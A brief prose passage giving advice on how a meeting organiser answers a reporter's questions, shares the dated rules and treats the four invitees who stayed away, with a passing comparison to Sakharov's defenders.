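When a reporter asks why the meeting took place at all, the organiser sends the dated page of rules and explains what the session was for. Some readers will still think that all twelve should have stayed away, as many of Sakharov's defenders would have done. The organiser should not tell the four who stayed away that they were wrong, and should invite them to the next meeting.
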